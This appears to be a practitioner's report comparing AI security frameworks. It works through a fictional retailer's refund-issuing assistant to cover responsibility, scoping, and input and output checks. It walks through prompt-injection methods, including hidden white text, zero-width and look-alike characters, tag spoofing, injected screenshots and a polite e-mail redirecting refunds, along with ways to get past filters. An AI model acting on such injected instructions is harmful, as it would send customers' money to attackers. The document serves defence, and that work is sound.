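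NIST's AI control overlays aren't ready. In an annotated outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes: an overview, then one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It planned to issue drafts of the first two by the third quarter of the US fiscal year (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still described the overlays as future work when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The newest document there was the January outline, which covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. The page had no drafts of the generative volume, which would apply to the assistant, or the agent volume, which would apply to its refunds.

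An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST's October update therefore renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The subject matter is the same, and the outline's examples are ordinary uses such as predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. Earlier documents keep their old wording, so a search for the overlays needs both names. The abbreviation "SI" can also be confusing because SP 800-53 has long used it as the prefix for its system and information integrity controls.

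That family is worth reading now because the controls that the outline proposes for the predictive overlay are already in the catalogue, including SI-10 on input validation, SI-15 on output filtering and SI-17 on fail-safe procedures. A private company outside the United States has little reason to wait for NIST's guidance on applying them to AI. However, the outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems, an assumption NIST has said it will reconsider. Many federal agencies will have implemented that baseline, but a mid-sized retailer probably has not, so the overlay would add to controls the retailer does not yet have.

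### Who does what

Frameworks mostly describe what should be true of a system, but in practice several companies run it. If each company believes a control is another's job, none of them implements it.

The AI Controls Matrix covers the division of duties more thoroughly than the other frameworks here. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* lists ownership among the attributes recorded for every control, and the Alliance publishes separate guidance for five roles, including *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. The three roles that matter most here are the *model provider*, which supplies the model; the *application provider*, which builds a product for end users on top of a model; and the deployer, which the matrix calls the "AI customer". The other two are cloud companies and the providers of orchestrated services.

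At least once a year, for example, model providers and application providers must have an assessment done by qualified assessors who are independent of the teams that build and run the system. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the customer instead obtains the provider's report, looks for gaps that matter to the intended use, and raises them. All parties must do security testing, but the customer also sets the acceptance criteria and should see the evidence before approving the system.

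Responsibility for input validation is divided more sharply. The shared guidance on that control applies to all the providers and excludes customers "unless otherwise specified". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) adds that application providers should focus their risk-based assessments on integration security, input and output validation, and user protection. The retailer is both application provider and deployer, so it has to build the filters and check that they work.

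There are many guides, but they are imprecise in places. For several auditing controls, the text for application providers only repeats the text for all providers, so a company still has to settle the details in its contracts.

Google's SAIF divides the duties more simply. It labels each of its 24 controls as one that "model creators", "model consumers" or both can implement. Creators alone are responsible for three, all about training data. Consumers alone are responsible for six, including limiting what an agent is allowed to do, getting the user's approval for its actions, and logging what it does. Both are responsible for input and output validation.

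Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions (MBSD, 2025) divides the work in a similar way. Its slide deck lists ten countermeasures to prompt injection and assigns vetting the training data and making the model more robust to the model's developer. The list also includes hardening the system instructions, checking prompts and retrieved data, and verifying output, which a company can do without access to the model's internals.

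Suppose the polite Portuguese e-mail gets through and the assistant tries to change the account that receives a refund. The model provider can train later versions to ignore such text more often. The retailer's engineers, as application provider, can make the payment software refuse any account that the customer has not confirmed. Its customer-service department, as deployer, can make sure a clerk notices the complaint from a customer whose refund went to the wrong account. The engineers' check would have stopped this payment whatever the model did, so they cannot leave the problem to the model provider.

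Because one company has two of the roles, nobody outside would notice if it skipped the customer's checks. A simple remedy is to treat the departments like separate firms. Engineering builds the assistant and supplies the test results, and customer service has the authority to refuse to launch it.

### When the model belongs to someone else

Like many companies, the retailer uses its model through an application programming interface (API), sending text to the supplier's servers and getting text back. The retailer cannot inspect the model's training data or weights. *The first real standard for AI security* estimates that most teams in this position control "maybe 10%" of what AISVS describes, and objects that some of the draft's chapters assume control that only companies training their own models have.

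The 10% estimate looks too low for a company that builds its own application. The article gives no count to support it, and it names five of the draft's 14 chapters, over a third, as ones such a team can act on: input, output, agents, MCP and human oversight. It leaves out access control, although only the retailer can ensure that customers see just their own orders. On Google's list, a company that stores no model of its own can still implement 17 of the 24 controls, at least in part. But 10% may be about right for a deployer that rents a finished chatbot.

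Whatever the true share, some requirements will remain out of the customer's reach, and for these the article recommends contract terms and requests for evidence. OWASP likewise suggests citing individual AISVS requirements when evaluating vendors. Under the Alliance's more detailed guide for customers, the customer tells its suppliers what it requires, regularly checks their compliance through third-party audits or contractual obligations, and tracks whether they have fixed the critical faults an auditor found.

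A useful contract clause is narrow enough to break. "The supplier shall maintain industry-leading safeguards" gives the retailer nothing to enforce. These invented terms would give it more:

- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes or withdraws the model version the assistant uses.
- Each year it provides its latest independent security report, including the auditor's exceptions.
- It provides results of prompt injection tests for each new version, with the method and the number of attempts.
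- It reports within 72 hours any security incident that exposes the retailer's data.
- It permits the retailer to attack its own assistant in a test environment.

The last term matters because *The first real standard for AI security* states that API users cannot run adversarial evaluations against someone else's model, whereas the Alliance's guide calls for customers to conduct independent security assessments and penetration tests. Both are partly right, because an API user can't examine the model from the inside but can send attacks to its own application and observe the results, as long as the supplier's terms allow it.

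Requiring evidence by contract is a limited remedy. A retailer of this size won't get a large AI company to change its standard terms, and may have to rely on the reports the company gives every customer. Those reports cover the supplier's tests of its own systems, and a model that resisted 99% of attacks in a laboratory may do worse when it reads the retailer's e-mails and has access to the retailer's tools. If a supplier can't produce any evidence, the article treats this as a vendor-risk decision. For the retailer, that would mean choosing another supplier, or keeping this one and lowering the amount the assistant can refund without a clerk.

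### A scoping record for the assistant

A scoping record lists which requirements apply to a system, which ones don't apply and why, and who is responsible for each. It should exist before anyone designs a control, because exclusions written shortly before an audit tend to cover controls the team failed to build.

The fictional retailer's record first identifies the system as the customer-service assistant, including its help pages, e-mail feed, classifier and refund software. The framework is AISVS 1.0, and the target is Level 2 because the assistant serves customers, handles personal data and issues refunds. Beard recommends Level 3 where business impact, regulatory exposure or pressure from attackers justifies it. The retailer judges that none of these justifies Level 3 here, because refunds above £50 go to a member of staff.

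| AISVS chapter | Decision | Reason | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data | Excluded for the main model, applies to the classifier | The supplier trains the model; the retailer trains the classifier on old support e-mails | Data science lead |
| 2. Input validation | Applies | Outsiders write most of the input | Lead engineer |
| 3. Model lifecycle | Applies in part | The retailer chooses the model version and writes the system instructions | Lead engineer |
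| 4. Infrastructure | Applies to the retailer's servers, supplier evidence for the rest | The supplier hosts the model | Platform manager |
| 5. Access control | Applies | Customers must see only their own orders | Security lead |
| 6. Supply chain | Supplier evidence for the main model, applies to the classifier | The classifier began as a free model from the internet | Procurement manager |
| 7. Behaviour and output | Applies | A reply can leak data or promise too much | Lead engineer |
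| 8. Memory and vector databases | Applies | The assistant searches the help pages | Search engineer |
| 9. Agents | Applies | The assistant can issue refunds | Payments manager |
| 10. MCP | Excluded | The tools connect through the retailer's own code | Security lead |
| 11. Adversarial robustness | Own tests and supplier evidence | The retailer can attack the application but cannot retrain the model | Security lead |
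| 12. Monitoring | Applies | Staff need to notice attacks that got through | Operations manager |

The classifier shows why broad exclusions are risky. The retailer doesn't train its main model, but it did train the classifier on old e-mails. If an attacker had planted misleading examples among them, the classifier might now let through messages it is meant to catch. Excluding all of chapter 1 on the grounds that "we don't train models" would have missed this risk.

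Excluded chapters also have owners, because the reason for excluding a chapter can stop applying. For example, a developer could install an MCP server to save time, and the security lead would need to know.

The table summarizes the full record, which has a line for every requirement. Each line needs something a tester can check. The requirement on agent credentials, v1.0-C9.4.3, does not set a schedule for changing them. The assistant uses credentials to log in to the refund software, so the retailer's entry sets one: "Every 30 days; owner, payments manager; evidence, key-management log." A tester can then fail the assistant for a 31-day-old key.

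The record also has a few lines for what AISVS leaves out. Article 50 requires a notice that customers are dealing with AI, and the customer-service manager is responsible for it. The web team is responsible for the chat page under OWASP's web standard. The last line lists the changes that reopen the record, such as a new tool, a new model supplier or a higher refund limit. The list also includes payment by instalments, because assessing customers' credit would put the assistant in the EU's high-risk class, and the retailer would have to reconsider Level 3 before offering instalments.

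## Controlling what reaches the model

In the retailer's scoping record, the lead engineer is responsible for input validation. This requires software that handles every message, document, photograph and tool result before the model processes it. Six frameworks cover this work, in detail ranging from a single sentence to enough to build from.

### Comparing the input requirements

Google's requirement is the shortest: "Block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models." A query is normally something a user types, so a company could claim to meet this requirement without checking e-mails or tool results. FINOS control CN01 includes these because it requires validation of all untrusted input. CN01 also covers sensitive data, because a model can memorise what people send it and later reveal it to somebody else.

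AISVS has the most detail. An appendix to the 14-chapter draft, available in a partly translated Japanese copy called *AI セキュリティコントロールインベントリ (AI Security Controls Inventory)*, lists 22 techniques for checking input, from removing invisible characters to detecting an attack split between a picture and its accompanying text. Later cuts may have removed some of them. The numbering has also changed. For example, the rotation of agent credentials is 9.4.4 in the draft but C9.4.3 in OWASP's version 1.0.

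AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, also sets a timetable. AIUC-1's *Security*, a summary of the standard's security requirements, describes monitoring for injection patterns with rules that the company updates every quarter. Real-time input filtering is optional and on a 12-month cycle, according to myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*. That control suggests moderation tools with a separate threshold for each risk category, and lets flagged content trigger either a block or a warning. A warning alone would fail to meet the FINOS requirement if the text still went to the model.

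An engineer may get the most practical help from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). Its technical guideline, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), mentions e-mail as a route for indirect prompt injection. The annex, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), shows where each check belongs and suggests instructions for a detector. The guideline leaves out AI agents because the ministry considers that technology too unsettled, so the retailer can follow its advice on input but needs other guidance for refunds.

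| Framework | Inputs it names | Where it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| AISVS (draft appendix) | Text, files, images, audio, tool output | Character handling, attacks spread over several media |
| FINOS CN01 | User queries, retrieved data, tool output | A duty to block or sanitise whatever the check detects |
| Google's SAIF | "Adversarial queries" | Nowhere; it has the broadest wording |
| AI Controls Matrix | Input in general | Gives the job to providers and normally excludes customers |
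| AIUC-1 | Inputs to the underlying model | Quarterly updates to detection rules |
| Japan's 総務省 guideline | Prompts, web pages, databases, e-mails | Sample criteria for a detector, reliability labels for sources |

All six texts therefore call for a check before the model runs, but none sets a minimum share of attacks that the check must catch.

### The input path

The engineer does the first step below while designing the system. Software does the rest, in this order, each time something is about to enter the context.

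| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Requirement it helps to meet | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the sources | Every feed into the context | A trust label for each | FINOS CN01, first part | Staff time whenever a feed changes | Unlabelled text in the context |
| 2. Identify the sender, limit the rate | A request | A request tied to an account | Google's application access control | Sign-in trouble for customers | Many new accounts sending similar text |
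| 3. Enforce size, type and schema | A raw e-mail, file or record | Expected fields and formats only | The Japanese guideline's length limit | Unusual but honest files bounce | Slow or expensive replies |
| 4. Normalise characters | Text as sent | A clean copy, a copy for matching, a list of removals | OWASP's guide on prompt injection | Damage to some symbols and languages | Disguised phrases turn up in logs |
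| 5. Mask personal data | The clean copy | Text with placeholders | FINOS CN01, second part | Lookups fail if a needed number is hidden | Card numbers in the model supplier's records |
| 6. Score | Both copies and the removals | Scores with reasons | FINOS CN01, second part; AIUC-1 | Delay, money, false positives | Staff learn of attacks from complaints |
| 7. Separate | Scored text | A labelled section of the context | The Japanese guideline on outside data | A longer context | Replies that obey an e-mail |
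| 8. Decide | Labels, flags and scores | Pass, clean, block or escalate | FINOS CN01, second part | Clerks' time | Detections with no recorded action |

### Trust levels for sources

The Japanese ministry suggests attaching a reliability level to outside data. Government announcements and major news organisations would rate high, and claims found only on anonymous message boards or social media would rate low. The AISVS draft instead ranks instructions, with the system's first, then the developer's, then the user's.

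The retailer's engineer records both reliability and authority, because they are separate properties. A help page can be completely accurate about kettles, but nothing written on it should cause the assistant to issue a refund.

| Source | Authority over the assistant | Reliability as information |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Full, once somebody has approved the change | High |
| Customer's typed message | May ask for help with that customer's own orders | Unverified |
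| Customer's e-mail | None until the customer confirms the request in a signed-in chat | Unverified |
| Help page | None | High while only staff can edit it |
| Order record: fields written by the shop's software | None | High |
| Order record: notes written by customers | None | Unverified |
| Photograph or voice message | None | Unverified |

The ministry's sample layout describes the user's section of the prompt as a trusted question or request. That may suit an office chatbot for employees. On a public chat page, however, the person typing could be the attacker, so the retailer gives typed messages limited authority.

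Labels also have to follow the text. If the assistant summarises an e-mail and software saves the summary in the customer's file, the summary is still untrusted when the assistant retrieves it a month later. OWASP uses the term *stored injection* for an attack that is saved in a data store and retrieved later, and advises checking a model's output if it may become another model's input.

### Identity, rate and format

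Signing in ties each message to an account, so software can count messages per customer. OWASP suggests using the IP address or device as a rough substitute when there is no sign-in. It also recommends a cap on total use, because an attacker may open many accounts.

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many attempts. In OWASP's example, an attack that takes 10,000 interactions at one per minute lasts about 167 hours, which gives staff a week to notice. Prompt injection may need only dozens or hundreds of attempts. At the same rate, a hundred attempts take an hour and forty minutes, and the limit doesn't slow a prepared attack that works the first time.

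Some attacks build up slowly over a conversation. OWASP warns that an assistant which refuses a request in the first turn may comply by the tenth, and that checks on single messages can miss this. The retailer can score the conversation so far as well as the newest message. The ministry mentions limiting the number of turns as another measure.

For e-mail, the software should verify that the message came from the domain in its sender line, because that line is easy to forge. This check doesn't establish who wrote the text, since an honest customer can forward a stranger's words and a thief can write from a customer's mailbox.

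The ministry recommends limiting input length to protect against denial-of-service attacks, which tie up the system with requests that take a lot of computation. OWASP adds that safety instructions can lose some of their effect in a very long input. The limit should also match the detector's capacity. If the detector processes only the first 2,000 words and the model processes 10,000, an attacker can put a malicious instruction at the end, where the detector won't see it.

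A *schema* lists the fields a record may have and the kind of value each may hold. For an order lookup, it might allow an eight-digit order number, a date, a price and a delivery status. The software drops everything else, including the note to the driver, which the assistant doesn't need for a refund. Dropping the field is safer than relying on a detector to scan it, because the text never enters the context. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* similarly advises developers to leave data out of the prompt if it fails the validation criteria.

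The AISVS draft adds constant-time validation. Every rejection takes the same time, whichever rule caused it, so an attacker can't use the delay to work out which rule to avoid.

### Characters and hidden text

Many characters look alike or are invisible, so an attacker can get a forbidden word past a pattern rule without changing how the word looks to a person. For example, the attacker can replace a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" or insert a zero-width space in the middle of the word.

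The remedy begins with *Unicode normalisation*, which converts different encodings of a character into one standard form. OWASP's documents differ on which form to use. The AISVS draft lists NFC, which merges a letter and a separate accent into one character. OWASP's guide suggests NFKC, which also replaces stylistic variants, such as the extra-wide letters used in East Asian typesetting. NFKC exposes more disguised text, but it can also change the meaning of ordinary text, such as by turning "2½-litre pan" into "21⁄2-litre pan".

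Keeping two copies avoids this problem. The model gets a gently cleaned version in NFC, while the pattern rules work on a heavily processed version that nobody needs to read. For the matching copy, OWASP recommends these further operations:

- Replace look-alike characters with a common form, using the Unicode Consortium's published data. Normalisation alone leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged.
- Treat a mixture of alphabets within one word as a warning sign.
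- Remove differences between capitals and small letters with a function that ignores the server's language setting. On a server configured for Turkish, ordinary lower-casing turns the "I" of "IGNORE" into a dotless "ı", and a rule that looks for "ignore" misses it.

Zero-width characters should go from both copies, at a small cost. Persian spelling uses one of them, and some emojis fall apart without another.

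White text on a white background needs separate treatment because its characters are ordinary. Converting a formatted e-mail to plain text discards the colours, so the hidden text becomes as prominent as the rest. The converter therefore has to find text that a person couldn't have seen, remove it from the model's copy and record the removal. Hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack, because many commercial e-mails contain an invisible line that supplies the inbox preview. A customer who forwards the shop's own order confirmation might trigger the flag.

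### Personal data

The software now substitutes placeholders for details the model doesn't need. For example, a card number becomes "card number 1", and the real number stays in a separate store that the model can't access. The payment software can look it up there if needed.

Masking comes before scoring because another company may run the detector. OWASP lists the security risk of sending prompts to an outside service as a drawback of using a second model as a detector.

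Card numbers are easy to find because they have a fixed length and a check digit. Personal details in ordinary prose are much harder to find. "Leave it with Joan next door, she's home after her operation" contains a name, a rough address and medical information, and a pattern rule would probably find none of them. A trained classifier can find more, but it will sometimes mask a product name or an order number, causing the lookup that needs it to fail.

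The retailer's own system instructions need the same care. The ministry advises keeping passwords, access keys and database names out of them and storing these details where the model has no direct access. A customer who tricks the assistant into revealing its instructions would then learn little beyond the refund policy.

### Documents, tool results, pictures and sound

Help pages reach the model through a vector database. Software converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and later retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the customer's question. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering* points out that ordinary security tools can't easily inspect or filter embeddings. The retailer should therefore run the input checks when somebody saves a page, before creating the embedding. It should also keep the original text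 so that staff can rescan every page after improving the detector.

Write access should be limited to the few people who edit help pages, and read access should depend on who is asking. The ministry suggests tagging each stored passage with the department or rank that may see it, then comparing the tag with the user's session. Without the tag, a customer's question about damaged goods might retrieve the staff page on how much compensation to offer before involving a manager.

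Tool results need checking each time they come back. The AISVS draft lists failing to do this as a common pitfall. According to Beard, version 1.0 includes screening MCP tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they enter the context. The retailer excluded the MCP chapter, but its order database returns customers' words just as an MCP tool would. Repeated checks add delay because a message that leads to two tool calls passes through the path three times. The retailer can limit this delay by checking numbers and dates only against the schema and running the slower detectors only on free text.

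The obvious danger with pictures is the text they can contain. OWASP gives the example of a helpdesk assistant that accepts screenshots. An attacker types an innocent question and uploads a screenshot that contains, in small, faint text, an instruction to reveal an access key. The retailer can extract the text from each photograph and send it through the path as untrusted input. *The first real standard for AI security* lists this among the draft's baseline requirements.

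Text extraction cannot detect an attack in an image that contains no text, such as OWASP's example of a normal-looking product photo whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to steer the model. A possible defence from research on image classifiers is to reduce the number of colours in the image, run the model on both the original and the reduced version, and treat a large difference between the results as a sign of tampering. The ministry includes this method but warns that defences for image classifiers don't necessarily work for models that combine pictures and language.

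A narrower design may be more dependable for the retailer. A separate model with no tools examines the photograph and can answer only "damaged", "not damaged" or "unclear". The assistant receives only that answer, not the picture. A doctored photograph, or one of somebody else's broken kettle, could still produce a false "damaged", but it can't pass an instruction to the assistant.

Voice messages raise a similar problem when software checks a transcript but the model processes the original recording, because the model may pick up something the transcript omits. Giving the model only the checked transcript removes the mismatch, but the model then loses the customer's tone of voice.

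### Choosing a detector

*Pattern rules* compare text with a list. The ministry's examples include "drop table", a database command that deletes a table and is unlikely to appear in a question about kettles. Rules are fast, take little compute and give the same result every time, and an engineer can see exactly why one fired. They miss any wording that isn't on the list.

A *trained classifier* learns from labelled examples and can recognise reworded versions of attacks in its training data. It is usually slower than a list of rules and much faster than a large language model. It can miss kinds of input that its training data lacks. The retailer trained its classifier on old support e-mails, and if nearly all of them were in English, that could explain why the polite Portuguese attack scored only 0.3.

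A *second language model* can assess the purpose of a text. For a chatbot connected to a database, the ministry suggests that this detector refuse any prompt meant to obtain details of the database's structure, change data, switch the model's role, or override, reveal or alter the model's instructions, and let all other prompts through. OWASP considers this kind of detector the best approach for high-risk situations.

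Such a detector can give different answers to the same text, and an attacker can write instructions to it in that text. It should therefore have no tools, and the surrounding software should accept only a fixed set of answers from it. An attacker who fools it can then get a message through but can't make it do anything else.

The ministry recommends combining methods because rules miss unknown attacks and language models make mistakes. Cost affects how to combine them. If the second model costs a penny per check (another invented figure), checking all 100,000 messages would cost £1,000 a day, while checking only the 5,000 that could lead to a refund would cost £50. Choosing messages by what is at stake also works better here than choosing those with middling classifier scores, since a score of 0.3 might never have triggered a second check.

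Operators can also use anomaly detection, which measures how far an input differs from normal traffic and needs no description of an attack. OWASP advises testing it on normal use and setting the threshold where the false positive rate is still acceptable. It also warns that some attacks look normal and some unusual inputs are harmless. If most customers write in English, every Portuguese e-mail is unusual, and a strict detector would send Portuguese-speaking customers to a slower queue.

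Prohibited content needs its own scores, and the AISVS draft lists classifiers for hate, violence, sexual material and illegal content. The software's response to a score should depend on the category. For example, a customer who swears about a cracked kettle still has a valid claim, so the software should send the message to a clerk rather than discard it.

### Separating and deciding

After scoring, the software assembles the context. The ministry suggests putting the user's request and the outside data in separately tagged sections. The system instructions tell the model to use the outside data only as supplementary information and not to follow instructions in it. If the model's developer trained it to rank instructions, the tags should match the format used in that training.

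An attacker may put a copy of the closing tag in an e-mail so that the text after it appears to be outside the data section. SQL injection uses a quotation mark in the same way. The software can prevent this by altering anything in the e-mail that resembles a tag, a role marker or a tool call. OWASP recommends doing so but notes that attacks in ordinary language still get through.

The software can then pass the text on, clean it, block it, or escalate it to a person. Cleaning is the riskiest option, because removing one banned string can create another. If a filter deletes "ignore" from "igignorenore", the remaining letters spell "ignore". The software should therefore check cleaned text again and block it if it fails a second time.

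Escalation is compatible with the FINOS duty to block or sanitise, provided the model doesn't receive the text while the clerk decides. If a detector breaks or times out, the retailer withholds from the model any message that could lead to a refund, and also sends it to a clerk. Customers whose messages are blocked get a neutral reply with a telephone number. A detailed explanation would help honest customers more, but it would also show attackers what to change.

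### Why detection is only one layer

None of these frameworks presents detection as sufficient. The Japanese ministry states that its measures cannot completely remove the causes of the threat, and it expects organisations to combine several of them. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security* lists multi-layered content filtering alongside safety instructions for the model, minimal permissions for agents and human review.

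OWASP sets out the reasoning most fully, listing seven layers and identifying a flaw in each of the first six. The first is the model's own training and instructions, but attackers can still mislead the model. The second is the filtering and detection described here, which new tricks will continue to get around. The other five limit the damage through human approval, automated monitoring, and three increasingly narrow ways of granting permissions. OWASP advises designing those five on the assumption that an injection has already succeeded.

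Companies usually test their detectors against a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. OWASP warns that defences tested only on fixed examples offer no guarantee against attackers who adapt.

Controls on the input path are still worth paying for. If, hypothetically, they stopped 90 of the retailer's 100 daily attacks, the payment limits and the clerks would have only ten to deal with. OWASP suggests improving detection until the other layers become more effective, and using tests tailored to the system to judge when that happens.

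### One e-mail, step by step

Suppose the retailer receives an e-mail about a cracked kettle, with a photograph attached. Below the signature, the attacker has added instructions in white text on a white background for the assistant to send the refund to a different bank account and refund several other orders as well. The attacker has disguised some of the words with zero-width spaces and look-alike letters, and has repeated the instructions in faint writing in the photograph.

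1. **Source.** The mail software labels the e-mail and the photograph as outside content with no authority.
2. **Sender and rate.** The address belongs to a real account, the domain check succeeds, and this is the customer's second e-mail of the day. Nothing looks wrong, because the attacker has taken over a genuine mailbox.
3. **Size, type and schema.** The message is short and the attachment is an ordinary JPEG file. Both pass.
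4. **Characters.** The converter finds 60 words in the same colour as the background. It removes them from the model's copy, saves them separately and raises a flag. It also deletes 14 zero-width spaces and flags a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters.
5. **Personal data.** A placeholder replaces the bank account number. The order number stays, because the assistant needs it for the lookup.
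6. **Scoring.** The visible complaint scores 0.05. The hidden paragraph scores 0.93, and a pattern rule matches a phrase in it now that the disguise has gone. The writing extracted from the photograph scores 0.88.
7. **Separation.** The software prepares the visible complaint as a tagged section of outside data, but doesn't send it yet.
8. **Decision.** Two scores exceed the threshold of 0.8, so the e-mail goes to a clerk and the model receives none of it.

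The software gives the hidden paragraph a high score only because it scores the text it removed. If the attacker had not altered the photograph and the software had scored only the cleaned copy, the only signs of an attack would have been the flags from the fourth step, and harmless e-mails can trigger the one for hidden text. The clerk could also miss the paragraph, because the white text is invisible in a normal mail program. The clerk would see a reasonable message from a customer with a broken kettle and release it. The review screen therefore has to show the hidden paragraph in a readable colour, next to the reason for the flag.

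A plainer attack is harder to stop. If the attacker writes the same request openly, in polite Portuguese and ordinary characters, with no photograph, the first five steps detect nothing unusual and the classifier returns 0.3. The second language model checks the e-mail because it involves a refund, but may not flag it. If it doesn't, the request reaches the assistant labelled as outside data, and the assistant may still act on it.

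## Checking what the model produces

If the polite Portuguese e-mail gets past the input checks, the model may produce a tool call that changes the refund account, then a reply telling the customer the change is complete. Neither has any effect until another program runs the call or displays the reply, so the retailer can still stop them. Checks at this point also catch mistakes that no attacker caused, such as a friendly, fluent reply that gets the refund policy wrong.

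### Four questions about an output

Checks can show whether an output is well formed, whether it is safe for the program that receives it, whether the retailer permits its content, and whether it is true. Each output below fails only one of these checks.

| Output | Well formed | Safe for the receiving program | Permitted | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund £39 on the kettle order", sent to payment software that expects an order number and a sum in separate fields | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
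| The surname O'Neill, sent to software that pastes it into a database command | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another customer's correct home address | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You can return the pan for a refund within 60 days", when the limit is 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An output that passes one check can still fail the others, because each check compares it with something different. A format check needs only a schema. Whether the output is safe depends on the program that receives it. For example, the apostrophe in O'Neill can end a value early in a database command but is harmless in a letter. Whether the output may include an address depends on who is reading it, and whether its claims are true depends on the retailer's actual policy.

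### What the frameworks ask for

The output chapter in the Japanese copy of the AISVS draft, *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, covers all four questions. The requirement numbers below come from that draft.

FINOS's *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation*, control CN02, requires organisations to check output for correct format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content before it reaches users, applications or plugins. It also requires them to redact, encode or reject output that violates policy. The list of checks does not include factual accuracy, although FINOS names misleading content among the threats the control relates to. A bank could therefore meet both requirements even if its chatbot misquoted an interest rate.

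Google again covers this control in one sentence, telling organisations to "block, nullify, or sanitize insecure output" before passing it on. It links the control to prompt injection, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, but not to false answers.

HITRUST, the certification company, has separate requirements for filtering and encoding. It expects the system to filter out sensitive data, such as personal phone numbers, before output reaches end users, "unless specifically required". It also expects the system to encode text from the model to prevent traditional injection attacks.

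AIUC-1 has the longest list of unwanted content. The list includes angry or distressed replies, high-risk advice, bias, deception, and anything outside the system's purpose, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary of the January 2026 version. A separate control covers *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Framework | Well formed | Safe for the receiving program | Permitted | True |
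|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS chapter 7 (draft) | Strict schema | Treat output as untrusted; no automatic requests to attackers' servers | Abuse, personal data, confidential data, system instructions | Confidence estimates, sources, claim matching |
| FINOS CN02 | Format check | Check for malicious patterns | Sensitive and inappropriate content | Not required |
| Google's SAIF | Not mentioned | "Insecure output" | Sensitive data, through the list of risks | Not mentioned |
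| HITRUST, these two requirements | Not mentioned | Encoding | Sensitive data | Not mentioned |
| AIUC-1 | An example under output security | Safeguards against vulnerabilities in output | Harmful, out-of-scope and company-defined categories; personal data | Safeguards against hallucination |

Only two of the five frameworks call for checking whether output is true, and neither sets an acceptable error rate. AIUC-1 requires safeguards to "detect and prevent" hallucinated output, but no known method does this every time. LatticeFlow's catalogue has a place for tests of whether a system passes each control, but it contains none for AIUC-1 yet.

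### The output path

The retailer's software runs these steps on each output. For tool calls, it skips the steps that apply only to text a person will read, and runs further checks before any money is transferred.

| Step | Question | Draft AISVS requirement | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate the schema | Well formed? | 7.1.1, Level 1 | One retry, then a fallback |
| 2. Identify the destination and its encoding | Safe for the receiver? | 7.1.3, Level 1 | The software refuses to pass the text on |
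| 3. Score the content | Permitted? | 7.3.1, Level 1 | A fixed reply or a clerk |
| 4. Mask personal and confidential data | Permitted? | 7.3.2, Level 1; 7.3.4, Level 2 | Masking, or a fallback |
| 5. Look for leaked system instructions | Permitted? | 7.3.7, Level 2 | A fallback |
| 6. Block content that loads automatically | Safe for the receiver? | 7.3.8, Level 2 | The software removes the link or image |
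| 7. Match claims to sources | True? | 7.8.1, Level 1; 7.8.2, Level 3 | A corrected reply or a clerk |
| 8. Send, replace or escalate | All four | 7.2.2, Level 2 | The customer gets the fallback |

The software chooses an encoding in step 2 but applies it just before delivery. Encoding the text earlier would fill it with codes such as `&#39;`, and the classifiers and masking rules might then miss a name they would normally detect. If a later step changes the text, the software repeats the earlier checks on the new version.

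### Schemas

The schema check rejects records with missing fields or values of the wrong type. An older OWASP draft, *V5. Secure LLM Integration*, also requires the record to contain no unnecessary fields. Extra fields matter if a later program acts on any field it finds. For example, a model influenced by an e-mail might add a field called "manager_approved".

Many model suppliers can enforce a schema during generation by excluding any token that would break it. Nakrani, in a book for practitioners, recommends this over asking the model for the right format and trying to repair its output. Enforcing the schema eliminates nearly all formatting errors, but it doesn't ensure that the values are correct. An eight-digit order number can satisfy the schema and still belong to another customer, so the software must also look up whose order it is.

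The AISVS draft requires a token limit or a stop sequence, a string that ends generation when it appears. These limits keep costs down and prevent runaway output, but they can cut a reply short. For example, "We can refund the pan if it is unopened" becomes an unconditional promise if generation ends after "pan". The software should check why generation stopped and reject any reply that reached the token limit.

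### Encoding for each destination

Text that is harmless in one program can run as a command in another. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists the resulting vulnerabilities by where the output is sent, and each destination needs its own remedy.

- **Web page.** The software replaces characters such as `<` with codes such as `&lt;`, so that the browser displays them instead of interpreting them. Without this, a script in the model's reply could run in the customer's browser.
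- **Database.** The software puts the model's text into a parameterised query as a value, which solves the O'Neill problem too.
- **Shell.** A shell is a program that carries out typed commands on a computer. The safest approach is never to give it text from a model. The model can choose from a short list of operations, and ordinary code then runs the chosen one.
- **File path.** The software looks up the file by an identifier, so the model can't steer it into another folder.
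- **E-mail template.** The software encodes the text and adds any links itself, since a convincing message from the shop's own address would be ideal for phishing.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* also covers web addresses that another program will open. A program on the retailer's network may be able to reach internal services that an outsider can't, so an address from the model could send it to one of those services.

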